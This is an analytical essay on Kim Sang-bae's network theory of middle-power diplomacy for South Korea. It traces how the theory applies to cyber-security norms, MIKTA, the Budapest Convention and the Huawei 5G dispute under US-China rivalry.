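# Kim Sang-bae's network middle-power strategy for Korea in technology competition

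## The theory of the network middle power, 2008 to 2014

Kim Sang-bae (also written Sangbae Kim) is a professor of international relations at Seoul National University. His central claim is that South Korea, which cannot match the United States or China in resources, gains influence in technology competition mainly from its position between other states. A state in that position can carry proposals between rivals, build coalitions of similar countries and help write rules. Kim calls the general framework behind this claim the network theory of world politics. He outlined it in Korean in 2008, applied it to middle powers in two 2011 articles, and published a book on it in 2014, *International Relations of Arachne*, named after the weaver of Greek myth.

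Kim studied technology before he developed the theory, beginning with research on standards in the computer industry. In an early paper, *Global IT Strategy and Digital Diplomacy Strategy*, he described information technology as a field in which cooperation between states had begun to overlay the older competition between national industries. His other books include *Virtual Spear and Mesh Shield*, on cyber security, and *Korea's middle power diplomacy* (2022), which he edited with Seungjoo Lee. Kim (2023) still used the phrase "virtual spear and mesh shield" to sum up cyber security in *The Evolution of Cyber Security*. The Cipher Brief, a security news outlet, lists among his interests the "inter-network politics" of American and Chinese rivalry in information technology, his term for competition between whole networks of states, firms and rules rather than between single states.

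### What the older definitions left out

A middle power is a state below the great powers but able to influence some international questions. Scholars agree on little beyond that. Nazala, in *Middle and Emerging Power in Foreign Policy Analysis*, lists functional, structural, psychological, behavioural, positional and identity-based approaches, some of which conflict. Most of the literature that Kim was answering defined middle powers by size or by conduct. A state qualifies by size if it falls in the middle of a ranking by national income, population or armed force, and by conduct if it works through multilateral bodies and acts as a good international citizen, with Canada and Australia as the models. Andrew Cooper, Richard Higgott and Kim Richard Nossal gave the behavioural account its best-known form in 1993. According to *Middle Power Diplomacy as Attractive Statecraft*, they divided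 middle powers' behaviour into three roles: catalysts, which supply the energy for an initiative and gather followers; facilitators, which set the agenda on a single issue and work through coalitions; and managers, which build institutions.

Kim objects that both accounts start from the attributes of the country. They yield general duties for all middle powers but little guidance for one in a particular structure, although structure may well constrain a middle power more than a great one. Jeffrey Robertson, a scholar of diplomacy who works in Seoul, points out in an article for the USC Center on Public Diplomacy that Australian and Canadian researchers wrote at a safe distance from the places where major powers' interests converge. Korea is one of those places, and a Canadian list of good deeds does not help its government decide whether or how to stand between the United States and China.

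Kim therefore defines a middle power more by its position in a network than by its size. Older writers also speak of a "positional" approach, but they mean position in a ranking, whereas Kim means location among the ties in a network. Emilie Hafner-Burton, Alexander Montgomery, Stacie Goddard and Daniel Nexon had already explained what states do by their relations. Kim claims a wider base for his version because most of the earlier work draws on social network theory alone, while he adds actor-network theory and the study of networks as a form of organisation.

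### Three borrowed ideas

The concept of the structural hole comes from the American sociologist Ronald Burt. It is a gap between two groups that lack a good direct link, and a broker who connects them can gain an advantage. Burt studied managers and firms. Someone with contacts in two departments that rarely talk hears the news from both, often before colleagues do, and can decide what to pass on and on what terms. In diplomacy, the hole might lie between two alliance systems, between rich and poor countries, or between two camps in a dispute over rules. The gap does not automatically give the broker an advantage. *Social Network Research in Organization Studies* (2017), a Korean survey, treats structural holes as one of the leading ideas in its field, but it also reviews research on the harm that networks can do and on how their effects depend on circumstances.

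Positional power is influence that comes from where an actor sits among others' ties, as distinct from what it owns. For the broker's kind of position the usual measure is betweenness centrality, from a 1977 paper by Linton Freeman that Kim cites. One takes every pair of other actors, finds the shortest chains of ties between them, and works out what share of those chains runs through the actor in question. For an actor k:

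B(k) = Σ gᵢⱼ(k) / gᵢⱼ

gᵢⱼ is the number of shortest paths between actors i and j, and gᵢⱼ(k) is the number of those paths that pass through k. The sum runs over every pair that does not include k, and pairs with no path between them add zero. A network of n actors has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 pairs that do not include k, and dividing B(k) by that number gives a score between 0 and 1.

Betweenness does not distinguish between kinds of broker, which is a drawback when analysing diplomacy. Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez, whom Kim also cites, sorted brokers in 1989 by the groups they belong to. A "liaison" belongs to neither of the sides it connects. A "representative" speaks to outsiders for its own group, and a "gatekeeper" controls what outsiders can bring in. Because South Korea has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1953, it can hardly be a liaison between Washington and Beijing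 on security questions, however much it trades with China. Chinese officials have good reason to see it as a representative of the American side.

The concept of translation comes from actor-network theory, which arose in the early 1980s. Hong (2013), in *Actor-Network Theory and North Korean Studies*, presents the theory as a criticism of separating people from things and society from nature. In translation, one actor redefines a problem and enrols others in solving it. Michel Callon set out four steps of this process in 1986, using the case of three marine biologists who hoped to restore the scallops of St Brieuc Bay, on the Breton coast.

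The biologists began with what Callon calls problematisation. They asked whether scallop larvae would attach themselves to collectors, as they did in Japan, and framed the question so that fishermen and fellow scientists could reach their own goals only through the biologists' programme. Next came interessement, in which the biologists drew the others away from rival courses by holding meetings for the fishermen and shielding the larvae from predators and currents with a net bag. Enrolment followed when each party, after some bargaining, took up a role. In the last step, mobilisation, a few delegates and a few counted larvae came to represent whole populations, and the biologists spoke for all of them. The alliance later broke down as the larvae stopped attaching and fishermen dredged the protected stock.

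In diplomacy, a middle power might restate an issue so that other governments need its help to resolve it, draw them away from competing proposals, settle who does what, and end up speaking for the group. Size helps at each step, but under the theory a small actor still has some room to start.

Kim's two main sources, social network analysis and actor-network theory, fit together less easily than his framework implies. Koo notes in *A Review of Researches on Networks in Economic Geography* that geographers use the first to examine a network's structure, while the second traces how that structure, and the power in it, came about. Kim needs social network analysis to find an opening in the network and translation, a concept from actor-network theory, to exploit it. But social network analysis takes the actors and their interests as given, and translation changes those interests, so a government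 that succeeds at translation makes its earlier analysis of the network out of date.

### How a position appears and disappears

An invented example, not taken from Kim, shows how fragile a high betweenness score can be. In each of two groups, three states are all directly linked to one another. Only Korea connects the groups, through one tie to the leading state of each. The six other states form 15 pairs. Six of these pairs are within a group and directly linked. The other nine span the two groups and can connect only through Korea, so Korea's betweenness is 9/15, or 0.6. The table compares this network with three possible changes to it.

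| Situation | Pairs of other states | Pairs that go through Korea | Korea's score | Leading states' scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korea is the only bridge | 15 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.53 each |
| A second broker has the same two ties | 21 | 4.5 | 0.21 | 0.50 each |
| The leading states link directly | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 each |
| Korea loses one of its ties | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 and 0 |

Adding a second broker state raises the number of pairs to 21 and creates an equally short route for all nine crossings, so Korea gets credit for half of each. A direct link between the leading states makes every crossing one step shorter. Korea keeps both its ties, but the shortest paths between the groups no longer use them. If there is no second broker or direct link and Korea loses a tie, the groups lose contact.

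Korea's wealth, army and industry are the same in all four rows, yet its position collapses. Two of the three changes require no action by Korea, so other states can create or destroy a broker's position. The last column shows that a direct link between the leading states does not lower their scores on this measure, so Korea keeps its place only while distrust prevents them from forming one. If the distrust grows until one of them makes Korea choose sides, Korea loses a tie and its score is zero again. A broker therefore benefits only when hostility between the leading states is moderate, which is not something it controls.

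The arithmetic is crude and at best measures an opportunity for influence. It counts a military alliance and a trade agreement as one tie each, and it assumes that proposals travel by the shortest route.

The Six-Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear programme ran from 2003 to 2009 among the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia. *Networked Politics and the North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2010) describes them as bargaining between opposed parties with no permanent institution, in which groupings formed and dissolved and mediators such as China did much to keep the negotiation from collapsing. The theory of structural holes does not limit the broker's role to middle powers, and in these talks, which were vital to Seoul, a great power with resources as well as ties did much of the brokering.

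A paper summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, an American research project, draws a similar condition from the history of Australia and Canada. It argues that successful middle-power diplomacy requires a niche, reliable coalition partners, sound institutions, and the support of the dominant power or at least its "benign neglect". It therefore advises Korea to build its regional strategy on solid cooperation with the United States. The advice is sensible, but following it also makes Korea less credible as a go-between with China.

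### Korean policy in the same years

Kim's articles appeared as Korean governments were starting to call the country a middle power. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations dates this practice from about 2008, but Jeong (2025), in *Rethinking Middle Power as Identity*, finds it earlier, in speeches under President Kim Dae-jung (1998 to 2003). Use of the label increased under Lee Myung-bak (2008 to 2013). Korea hosted the G20 summit in November 2010, a forum on aid effectiveness in Busan in December 2011 and the Nuclear Security Summit in March 2012. According to Jeong, Lee's government presented Korea as an agenda-setter that could mediate between major powers and shape norms on development and green growth.

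The G20 suited this ambition because it gave middle powers a seat alongside the great powers. *Positioning the third wave of middle power diplomacy* distinguishes early post-war activity around the United Nations from later bursts of activism on single issues, and ties the current wave to the informal institutions of the G20. An essay on Korean diplomacy in *Global Korea*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called on middle powers to fill "the lacunae" of great-power politics, an idea close to Burt's but without the sociological theory.

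The term became official policy in 2013 under Park Geun-hye. Her foreign minister, Yun Byung-se, quoted by Jeong, described Korea as a "regime designer, good coordinator, and bridge". The vocabulary is recognisable from Kim's work, but the ministry may not have taken it from him. Robertson's *South Korea and the middle power revival school* (2023), written for the Korea Economic Institute of America, explains that Korean academics compete for influence on policy and often become senior officials or presidential advisers, which gave their ideas a route into government. He names the network approach as one of three in Korean scholarship. The other two adopt the Canadian and Australian concept unchanged or adapt it to a position between larger powers. But he traces no decision to the network approach, and the government could have wanted to host summits without a theory of structural holes.

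Kim's colleagues took the idea abroad. Young-Sun Ha, who had edited two books on networks with Kim, proposed a "complex network strategy" for Korea in *The U.S.-China Era and Korea's Complex Network Strategy* (2012), a set of slides hosted by the Brookings Institution in Washington. The slides open with projections that China's economy would grow from about 5.4 trillion dollars in 2010 to 9.4 trillion in 2015, and the United States' from 14.8 trillion to 18.3 trillion. Korea's network strategy comes in the last part, so even its advocates considered network position only after comparing resources.

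The policy that most resembles a network strategy is MIKTA, an informal group of Mexico, Indonesia, Korea, Turkey and Australia that began in 2013. All five belong to the G20, but at the time none belonged to the G7 group of rich democracies or to BRICS, which then consisted of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Indonesia joined BRICS in January 2025. *Coalition Building and Middle Power Diplomacy* (2016) argues that MIKTA rests on diversity and weak ties, whereas earlier middle-power coalitions relied on common features and strong ties. The idea of weak ties comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who argued in 1973 that acquaintances are more useful than close friends for fresh information because they move in other circles. This is a fair argument for a wide and loose group, but it is less convincing when members must spend money or annoy an ally for a common cause.

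Around 2015, Lee Jaehyon of the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, already saw MIKTA crowding out the middle-power diplomacy it should have served. He counted seven general foreign-policy speeches by the foreign minister since the start of 2014. One mentioned middle-power diplomacy, and the other six mentioned only MIKTA. The group's agenda also lacked focus. In September 2014 its ministers agreed to share knowledge and cooperate on public diplomacy, but two months later the agenda covered food security, sustainable development, climate change, energy, the world economy and trade. Australia, Indonesia and Korea at least shared membership of the East Asia Summit, while Mexico and Turkey were far from them and from each other. The group had agreed only on an online secretariat. Lee wanted a proper secretariat, working-level meetings and a clear priority for global problems over favours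 among members.

MIKTA was an attempt at coalition diplomacy, which means gathering states with similar interests so that they have influence as a group. It was not yet brokerage, which would have required members of the G7 and BRICS to use MIKTA to reach one another. They already met face to face in the G20, which is the direct link in the third row of the table.

### Criticism

Kim describes the main English statement of his theory as more theory development than empirical analysis. It derives conditions under which a Korean middle-power role becomes more or less likely and applies them to Northeast Asia. His description is accurate, and it limits what anyone can claim for the theory. Testing it would require a record of Korea's ties before a negotiation, an outcome Korea wanted, and a comparison country with similar resources but a worse network position. CSIS's *The Korean Pivot* is less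 careful, asserting that Korea's influence becomes "exponentially greater" when it occupies a "key positional node". That phrase is figurative, and a measurement would be more useful.

Inconsistent policy is a more practical problem. Robertson observes that each administration of the past two decades has pursued its own interpretation of middle-power diplomacy, partly because each president brought different academics into office. In *South Korea's (incomplete) middle-power diplomacy toward ASEAN*, Howe and Park (2019) find that policy towards the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had different conceptual foundations under three successive presidents, and they call the diplomacy incomplete. *South Korea's Middle Power Diplomacy* (2016) attributes a lack of direction largely to the poor choice of agendas. Policy kept changing after Kim's first phase. The Japan Institute of International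 Affairs (JIIA) contrasts Moon Jae-in's policies towards Korea's northern and southern neighbours, Yoon Suk Yeol's bid for a larger role alongside the G7 and NATO, and the "pragmatic diplomacy" of Lee Jae-myung, president since June 2025.

Changes of president matter more for a theory of position than for a theory of size. Korean presidents serve a single five-year term, and although a new president does not shrink the economy, a tie weakens if the partner expects the next government to drop it. Jeong partly answers this concern by noting that Yoon's slogan of a "Global Pivotal State" largely avoided the words "middle power" yet kept the functions of building bridges, shaping norms and working through multilateral bodies. Ishida, in *The Republic of Korea*, likewise finds a middle-power identity in the country's present Indo-Pacific policy, but one that involves deliberate distance from the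 power politics of Washington and Beijing. However, Korea could keep a middle-power identity even if its ties lapsed, and Kim's theory depends on the ties.

Robertson and Andrew Carr argued in 2023 that middle powers, including Korea, no longer behave as the literature expects and that the term belongs to history. Robertson had earlier singled out Kim's work as pointing to the future of the field. Jeong answers that the concept still shapes how Korea sees itself, whatever its analytical value. Kim could give a better answer, because Robertson and Carr criticize a definition based on conduct. A definition based on position does not require Korea to be a good international citizen, though it does require evidence that the position exists on each issue.

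The most searching criticism concerns whose order a middle power serves. Callahan (2022), in *Understanding South Korean middle power diplomacy discourses through the concept of Sadae*, compares current Korean writing on middle powers with *sadae*, "serving the great", premodern Korea's practice of deferring to a greater power. Callahan argues that the two are alike because the current writing seeks to secure a liberal international order under Western and American leadership, as though that order were universal and not one of several in history. Saeme Kim's (2021) "principled middle power diplomacy" is an example of the kind of position Callahan criticizes. It would have Korea act by rules and values that uphold the liberal order, so as to soften great-power rivalry. Han and Hwang (2026), in *The Global South as Mirror and Stage*, examine how Korean writing treats poorer countries rather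 than greater powers. They find that it uses these countries as a mirror for Korea's own success and a stage for its global role, and may reproduce the hierarchy that Korea climbed.

Kim's network theory is less open to this charge than most, since a structural hole can lie between any two camps, liberal or not, but its practical advice is more vulnerable. A broker benefits from the gap between two powers and has no obvious interest in closing it, and a state that seeks influence by helping to write rules has usually accepted the forum in which others write them.

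## Cyber security and international norms, 2013 to 2018

Kim went further in his work on cyber security than in his general theory by mapping the networks around Korea and naming strategies for using them. Cyber security was a pressing issue in Seoul. In March 2013 an attack paralysed the computer networks of South Korean broadcasters and banks, and later that year the government hosted an international conference on rules for cyberspace.

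### Attackers behind other people's computers

The phrase "virtual spear and mesh shield" adapts an old story about a merchant who boasted that his spear could pierce any shield and that his shield could stop any spear. In Kim's version, the spear is invisible and the shield is a net full of holes. An attacker needs to find only one of the internet's many flaws, so attack generally has the advantage over defence.

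States also share this field with hackers, criminal groups and technology companies, and some governments work through them to stay hidden. Kim sorts attacks by purpose (destruction, disruption or theft) and by attacker (state, group or individual), but warns that these categories overlap in real cases. Drawing on actor-network theory, he even counts viruses and other malicious programs as "non-human actors". One can accept his practical point, that an attack can spread beyond its target and harm the attacker as well, without treating programs as actors.

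Identifying the attacker is even harder. Kim's slides for a November 2022 lecture list attacks that South Korean authorities blamed on North Korea, including these five.

| Date | Target | Route | Grounds for blaming North Korea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2009 | 23 websites, including the South Korean presidency and the US Treasury | About 270,000 hijacked computers and 435 servers in 61 countries | An internet address that North Korea's communications ministry had used |
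| March 2011 | Government agencies and banks | About 100,000 hijacked computers and 746 servers in 70 countries | Same method as in July 2009 |
| April 2011 | Nonghyup, a bank | 27 servers in 13 countries | An address that North Korean military intelligence had used |
| June 2012 | JoongAng Ilbo, a newspaper | 2 servers in South Korea and 17 in ten other countries | Addresses that a North Korean company rented from a Chinese one |
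| March 2013 | Broadcasters and banks | 49 relay points in South Korea and abroad | Addresses and methods similar to those of July 2009 |

Most of the machines belonged to people who had no part in the attack. The attribution of the March 2011 attack, and part of the attribution of the March 2013 attack, rests on a resemblance to the July 2009 attack, so a mistake about the earliest attack would carry over to the later ones. Kim does not dispute the findings, but he concludes that where strict proof is unavailable, the account of who attacked and how becomes part of the contest.

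### From nuisance to geopolitics

Kim borrows the term "emergence" from complexity theory to explain how hacking became a matter of war and peace. In emergence, many small interactions produce a new pattern that none of them contained. Incidents first multiply and diversify, then become linked to other issues, such as trade secrets, elections, supply chains and, in the late 2010s, the Chinese company Huawei's network equipment. Finally, governments become prominent, as attackers or as accusers. In July 2021, President Joe Biden warned that cyberattacks could lead to a real war.

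The attack on Sony Pictures in 2014 went through these stages in weeks. Hackers tried to stop the release of a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader. On 19 December the FBI named North Korea as the culprit. Two days later President Barack Obama called the attack "cyber vandalism" and promised a proportionate response. He ordered sanctions in January and April 2015. Also in December 2014, a hacker posing as an anti-nuclear group leaked documents from South Korea's nuclear power company and threatened to destroy its reactors unless they shut down by the 25th. The reactors ran normally. Kim treats the nuclear case mainly as psychological warfare, since the threat had its effect without any physical damage.

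Kim uses the term "complex geopolitics" for the view that territorial rivalry now works together with technology, cross-border networks and the way threats are described. The division of the peninsula explains why North Korea would attack Seoul, but not why the attack ran through 61 countries or why an attack on a film studio led to sanctions. The concept is a good checklist but a weaker explanation, because it allows so many causes that hardly any event could count against it, and because Kim sets no threshold at which a series of crimes becomes a geopolitical issue.

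In 2026, a senior South Korean diplomat still made the link Kim described, treating cryptocurrency theft as a global security problem (The Korea Herald, *Senior Seoul diplomat says crypto heists carry 'significant' intl. security implications*).

### Three levels of inter-network politics

Koreans traditionally call the United States, China, Japan and Russia the "four neighbouring powers". Kim (2017), in *Four neighbouring network-states and South Korea in cyber security*, changes one syllable of the Korean phrase to make them four neighbouring *networks*. He argues that in cyber security the pattern of relations among them matters more than what each can do alone. Inter-network politics takes place at three levels. In Northeast Asia, the United States and China compete for hegemony. Across the wider region, an Asia-Pacific architecture of institutions competes with an East Asian one. In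 global governance, Western and non-Western camps compete over norms.

Kim analyses all three using the concepts of the structural hole, positional power and the broker. By his account, Korea's opening in Northeast Asia would lie between the United States and China. This is a poor opening because Korea is allied with the United States, and the two powers can deal with each other directly, as Obama and Xi Jinping did in 2015 when they agreed to limit cyberattacks. Kim notes that the attacks continued, but a Korean broker could hardly have enforced the agreement either.

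At the regional level, the gap would lie between institutions built around the United States and its allies and those built around East Asian states. Korea takes part in both, but so do Japan and several Southeast Asian countries, so Korea is only one of many countries that could connect them.

The gap between the Western and non-Western camps looks more promising for Korea. According to Kim's slides, the two camps disagree about whether existing international law applies to cyberspace, whether states need new binding rules, and whether there should be a regular forum for consultation. These disputes depend on wording and votes, and a country without great military power can contribute to both.

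### Brokerage, collection and complement

Kim had already proposed three strategies for Korea in a 2014 article on cyber security. *Brokerage* means acting as a go-between where the interests of larger players leave a gap. *Collection*, or coalition diplomacy, means gathering like-minded states. *Complement* means supplying rules, agendas or principles that the great powers' designs lack, since a middle power cannot design the whole system. This last strategy is close to norm diplomacy.

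South Korea's longest record is in collection. It discussed cyber issues in the MIKTA group and was a founding member of the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build their defences. By Kim's count, it has also held cyber policy consultations with more than 20 countries. These ties are real, but they do not show that the partners ever acted as a bloc.

The leading example of complement is the 2013 Seoul Conference on Cyberspace, part of a series that Britain had started in London. A year later, South Korea hosted the plenipotentiary conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The pairing was shrewd because Western governments preferred the London series, which included companies and civil society groups, while Russia and China wanted a larger role for bodies such as the ITU, in which governments decide. Korea showed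 that it could bring both camps to its conferences. A host can influence the agenda, but to count as complement in Kim's sense, a conference should produce a rule that others use, and neither event produced such a rule from Korea.

Brokerage is the hardest strategy to document. South Korea took part in the UN Groups of Governmental Experts, small bodies that tried to agree on how states should behave in cyberspace. *Cyber Resilience and Diplomacy in the Republic of Korea* provides the best evidence in Kim's favour. It draws on interviews with officials, diplomats and outside experts, and concludes that Korean diplomats "evolved as brokers" in negotiations on norms. It also finds that Korea's cyber diplomacy mainly serves to protect networks at home. Diplomats may overrate their own mediation, so a draft text that Korean diplomats had passed between the camps would be stronger evidence.

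The expert group that ended in 2017 failed to agree on a report. In December 2018 the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution, backed by Russia and China, to set up an Open-Ended Working Group in which every member state could take part. The United States and the European Union voted against it, and South Korea abstained. The German Marshall Fund's *The United States and the EU Should Not Underestimate Cyber Champions like South Korea* (2019) interprets the abstention as a hedge between the United States, which protected South Korea, and China, whose support Seoul needed for its opening to North Korea.

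That reading is plausible, but a broker carries proposals between the two sides, and a country that hedges by abstaining only avoids offending them. The UN then ran the working group alongside a new expert group, which settled the camps' dispute over which forum to use. South Korea did not get one of the expert group's 25 seats for 2019 to 2021, so it was absent from the smaller forum, where a broker would most want to be. The German Marshall Fund does not link this absence to the vote.

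### The critique of June 2015

Three and a half years before that vote, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) article *South Korea's Difficult Path as a Middle Power in International Cyber Politics* argued that all this activity changed little. The foreign ministry claimed that the Seoul Conference had "reinforced Korea's stature as an agenda-setter". Yet relations among the great powers in cyberspace were worsening, and in CFR's view a middle power should lead when they disagree.

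The article gives several reasons for Korea's weak influence. The North Korean threat dominates its agenda, and cyber security is more closely tied to national survival in Korea than in any other country. This focus draws attention to Korea's weaknesses and leaves less for global questions. Korea also depends on the United States for its defence, so other countries find it hard to see Korea as an independent broker. Finally, it has no distinctive model to offer. It is among the most connected countries in the world, but it struggles with the same problems as other countries.

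CFR anticipates the objection that Korea sometimes departs from American policy. Korea had not joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which Washington supported, and had not followed the United States in rejecting the revised telecommunications treaty of 2012. Neither choice gained it standing with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

Kim had presented Korea's position as a dilemma before CFR's critique did. His theory best answers the objection that Korea lacks a model, because a broker needs the trust of both sides more than it needs stronger cyber defences than theirs. That answer works less well for the role of complement, which requires Korea to contribute something. The German Marshall Fund instead treats Korea's long experience of attacks as an asset from which Americans and Europeans could learn. That experience may well be an asset, but expertise is a resource that Korea owns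 and would not count as positional power.

Kim describes the dilemma of dependence accurately but does not show a good way out of it. The two departures from American policy are the closest thing to a test in the dispute, and they suggest that loosening one tie does not create another. North Korea makes the dilemma worse because each attack gives Seoul a reason to move closer to Washington, yet North Korea is not one of the four networks on Kim's map. CFR does apply a demanding standard, though, since no country of any size stopped relations in cyberspace from deteriorating. Comparing Korea with states of similar means would be a fairer test.

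The vulnerability remains. Park Ji-won (2026), in *Nearly 100,000 cyberattacks hit foreign ministry, affiliates in 6 months*, reports that attacks on the foreign ministry, which is in charge of cyber diplomacy, and its agencies nearly tripled in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier.

### Korea's position by 2026

Since 2018 South Korea has moved closer to its allies. *International Cyber Operations* (So Jeong Kim, 2026), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, compares two national strategies. The 2019 strategy, under Moon Jae-in, stressed resilience and defence. The 2024 strategy, under Yoon Suk Yeol, named North Korea as a major threat and called for pre-emptive action against attackers. Korea has also worked with allies to impose sanctions and to name culprits publicly. The foreign ministry still promotes norms while the defence ministry builds offensive capabilities.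 Attempts since 2006 to pass a general cyber security law have failed, partly because the public distrusts the intelligence service that would lead the work.

In 2020 the UN General Assembly set up a second Open-Ended Working Group, for 2021 to 2025. Korea had abstained on the creation of the first. At the new group's last session, in July 2025, Korea published its first official statement on how international law applies in cyberspace, as Shin So-hyun of the Asan Institute (2025) explains. In it, Korea holds that existing international law applies, including the rules on sovereignty, non-intervention and self-defence. Thirty-three states had published such statements by then, so Korea was not among the first. It took the Western side on one of the questions that Kim says divide the camps. States at the session also agreed on a permanent UN forum to follow the working group.

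Korea has been slower to join the Budapest Convention, which obliges members to criminalise acts such as illegal access to computers and to help one another obtain electronic evidence. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Accelerating Preparations for Joining the Cybercrime Convention*, Korea declared its interest in October 2022 and received an invitation in June 2023. Domestic demand for joining came largely from digital sex crimes, which often involve servers abroad, and had little to do with Korea's role as a go-between. Accession then stalled because Korean law did not let investigators ask companies to preserve data before users deleted it. An October 2025 bill described by the same newspaper would have allowed requests to preserve data for up to 90 days, with two extensions of up to 20 days each.

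A preservation system took effect on 1 July 2026, as Park Woo-jin (2026) reported for the news agency Newspim. On that date the Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) listed 82 parties and still placed Korea among the 13 invited states. Invited states may observe the convention's committee, but only parties are full members. A second protocol, on sharing electronic evidence, had opened for signature in May 2022, five months before Korea applied to join the convention. The delay was damaging for a country that hopes to gain influence by helping to write rules. Its immediate cause was a gap in criminal procedure, not pressure from Washington or Beijing.

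A rival UN convention on cybercrime, which Russia first proposed, opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. *Calling on the Korean Government to Decline Accession* (2025), a statement by the Korean digital rights group Open Net, warns that ratifying it would weaken human rights protections in Korea. The convention also complicates Kim's picture of two camps, because Australia, Austria and Belgium signed it on the same day as Algeria and Belarus (Dutch Treaty Database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). If Western governments join both treaties, they have less need for a mediator between the camps.

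Recent writing still describes an opportunity for middle powers. *Bridging the Geopolitical Divide in Cyber Governance* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) expects them to steady the talks on norms, within tight domestic and international limits. Jo (2025) prefers small, flexible groups to broad UN negotiations and proposes Songdo, a district of Incheon, as a regional centre for responding to cyber incidents.

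The Korean police have already gathered a much larger group in Songdo, where they held the first general assembly of the International Investigative Cooperation Alliance in October 2026, according to the Herald Business newspaper. The 52-country body adopted a resolution with basic principles for joint action against online scams, the financial daily Edaily reported. Gathering these countries is collection, and it will also be complement if other police forces apply the principles. It was easier than brokerage at the UN, where several governments want to keep their freedom to spy, because nearly every government wants to catch fraudsters.

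## Standards and platforms under US–China rivalry, 2018 to 2023

The rivalry between the United States and China led Kim back to his first subject, technical standards. A standard is a specification that lets products from different makers work together, and a firm that controls one can set terms for everyone else. Kim's 2007 book on the Japanese computer industry was about "Wintelism", a word Michael Borrus and John Zysman coined in the 1990s from Microsoft's Windows and Intel's chips. Kim still uses the word in his lecture slides of December 2024 as a symbol of structural power in computing, the power to set the rules under which others compete.

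In the 1980s NEC sold more than half of Japan's personal computers. Its machines used NEC's own design and could not run software written for IBM-type machines. After 1990 IBM-type machines could display Japanese without special hardware, and Windows then let the same programs run on both. Buyers had less reason to stay with NEC, which moved to the common design in 1997. Japanese firms still made excellent memory chips and screens, but Microsoft and Intel set the standards for personal computers.

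After Wintelism, Kim describes "Googlearchy", the dominance of a few American internet platforms and of Google's search algorithm, and then the group of phone makers that use Google's Android system. China sought an alternative to each: its own version of the free operating system Linux, a national internet behind a firewall, and Huawei's HarmonyOS for phones.

In his pandemic-era essay on platform competition, Kim uses market shares to show how far China had got. After Google withdrew its search engine from mainland China in 2010, Baidu took 70 to 80 per cent of the search market. Chinese phone makers, however, kept using the open-source core of Android, which ran on more than 80 per cent of phones in China. Worldwide, Android and Apple's iOS together held over 99 per cent of the mobile operating system market in December 2020.

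### Technology, standards and attraction

Kim divides digital competition into three levels and treats them as successive thresholds, so a country can pass one and fail at the next.

The lowest level is technology, the ability to make the product at all. China accounts for about 45 per cent of world demand for semiconductors and spends more on importing them than on importing oil. Its "Made in China 2025" plan therefore aimed for 70 per cent self-sufficiency. Washington could pressure Chinese firms because almost every chip maker in the world uses American technology. Kim sums up that China has caught up in applied technology but remains weak in the original technology on which it depends.

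A good product is not enough to succeed in competition over standards and platforms. Huawei unveiled HarmonyOS in August 2019 as a fallback in case it lost access to Android, and made it compatible with Android apps. Kim doubted that buyers abroad would want a phone without Gmail, YouTube and Google's app store, even if HarmonyOS worked well.

Attraction is the ability to win users by appeal, and Kim's best example is TikTok, the video service of the Chinese company ByteDance. He attributes its success to very short videos that depend little on language, and to good automatic translation and recommendations. In August 2020 President Donald Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American assets, and China responded by restricting the export of recommendation algorithms.

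The levels are harder to separate than the model implies. TikTok becomes more appealing as more people post on it, and the same network effect makes a technical standard hard to displace. The model explains sanctions better. Kim Sang-bae argues that the United States leads partly because its open systems attract foreign developers, who come to depend on them. Sanctions exploit that dependence, but they also push the target to build a separate system. Huawei's recovery fits this argument. Inhan Kim, in *Huawei's Comeback and its Implications for the U.S.-China Tech Rivalry*, attributes it to state bailouts, investment in Chinese chip-making, stockpiled components, new businesses such as cloud computing, and networks of partners that helped the company get around the restrictions.

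### Huawei and the Korean operators

By Kim's figures, Huawei had 28 per cent of the world market for mobile network equipment in 2018, more than any competitor, and charged 20 to 30 per cent less. In February American intelligence agencies warned against its products. In August an American defence law barred it from government purchasing, and in December Canada arrested its finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at Washington's request. Early in 2019 the United States began asking friendly governments to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks. In May Trump declared a national emergency and told American companies to stop dealing with Huawei.

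The United States alleged that hidden "back doors" in Huawei's equipment could send sensitive data to China. Huawei and the Chinese government replied that Washington had no objective evidence and was exaggerating the threat for other ends. In a chapter of *Between the Eagle & the Dragon* (Terry, 2022), Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that there is reason for concern even if no back door is found, because a 2017 Chinese law obliges every organisation to assist the intelligence services.

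Without judging who was right, Kim analyses the dispute as securitisation, in which officials present an issue as a security threat and so remove it from ordinary politics. For Korea, this meant that the choice of 5G equipment, until then a technical and commercial matter, could become a diplomatic and security one.

Seoul had recently faced a similar choice. In 2016 it agreed to host THAAD, an American missile-defence system, and China retaliated against Korean businesses. Terry cites an estimate that the Korean economy lost 7.5 billion dollars in 2017 alone. According to Kim, when the Huawei question arose in 2019, the Korean government left the decision to individual companies and put off stating a view.

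Among Korea's mobile carriers, SK Telecom and KT bought 5G equipment from Samsung, Ericsson and Nokia. LG Uplus, which already had Huawei equipment in its 4G network, bought from Huawei as well. In 2020 the US State Department launched the Clean Network, a campaign to remove Chinese companies from mobile networks, app stores, cloud services and undersea cables. The department listed SK Telecom and KT as "clean" operators but not LG Uplus.

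By leaving the decision on Huawei equipment to the operators, Korea avoided a repeat of the THAAD retaliation and opened its 5G service in April 2019, among the first countries to do so. But Seoul was not acting as a broker. Washington wanted Korean operators to reject Huawei and Beijing wanted them to keep it, so neither needed Seoul to carry a proposal to the other. Korea also had a stake in the outcome, since Samsung competes with Huawei for network contracts.

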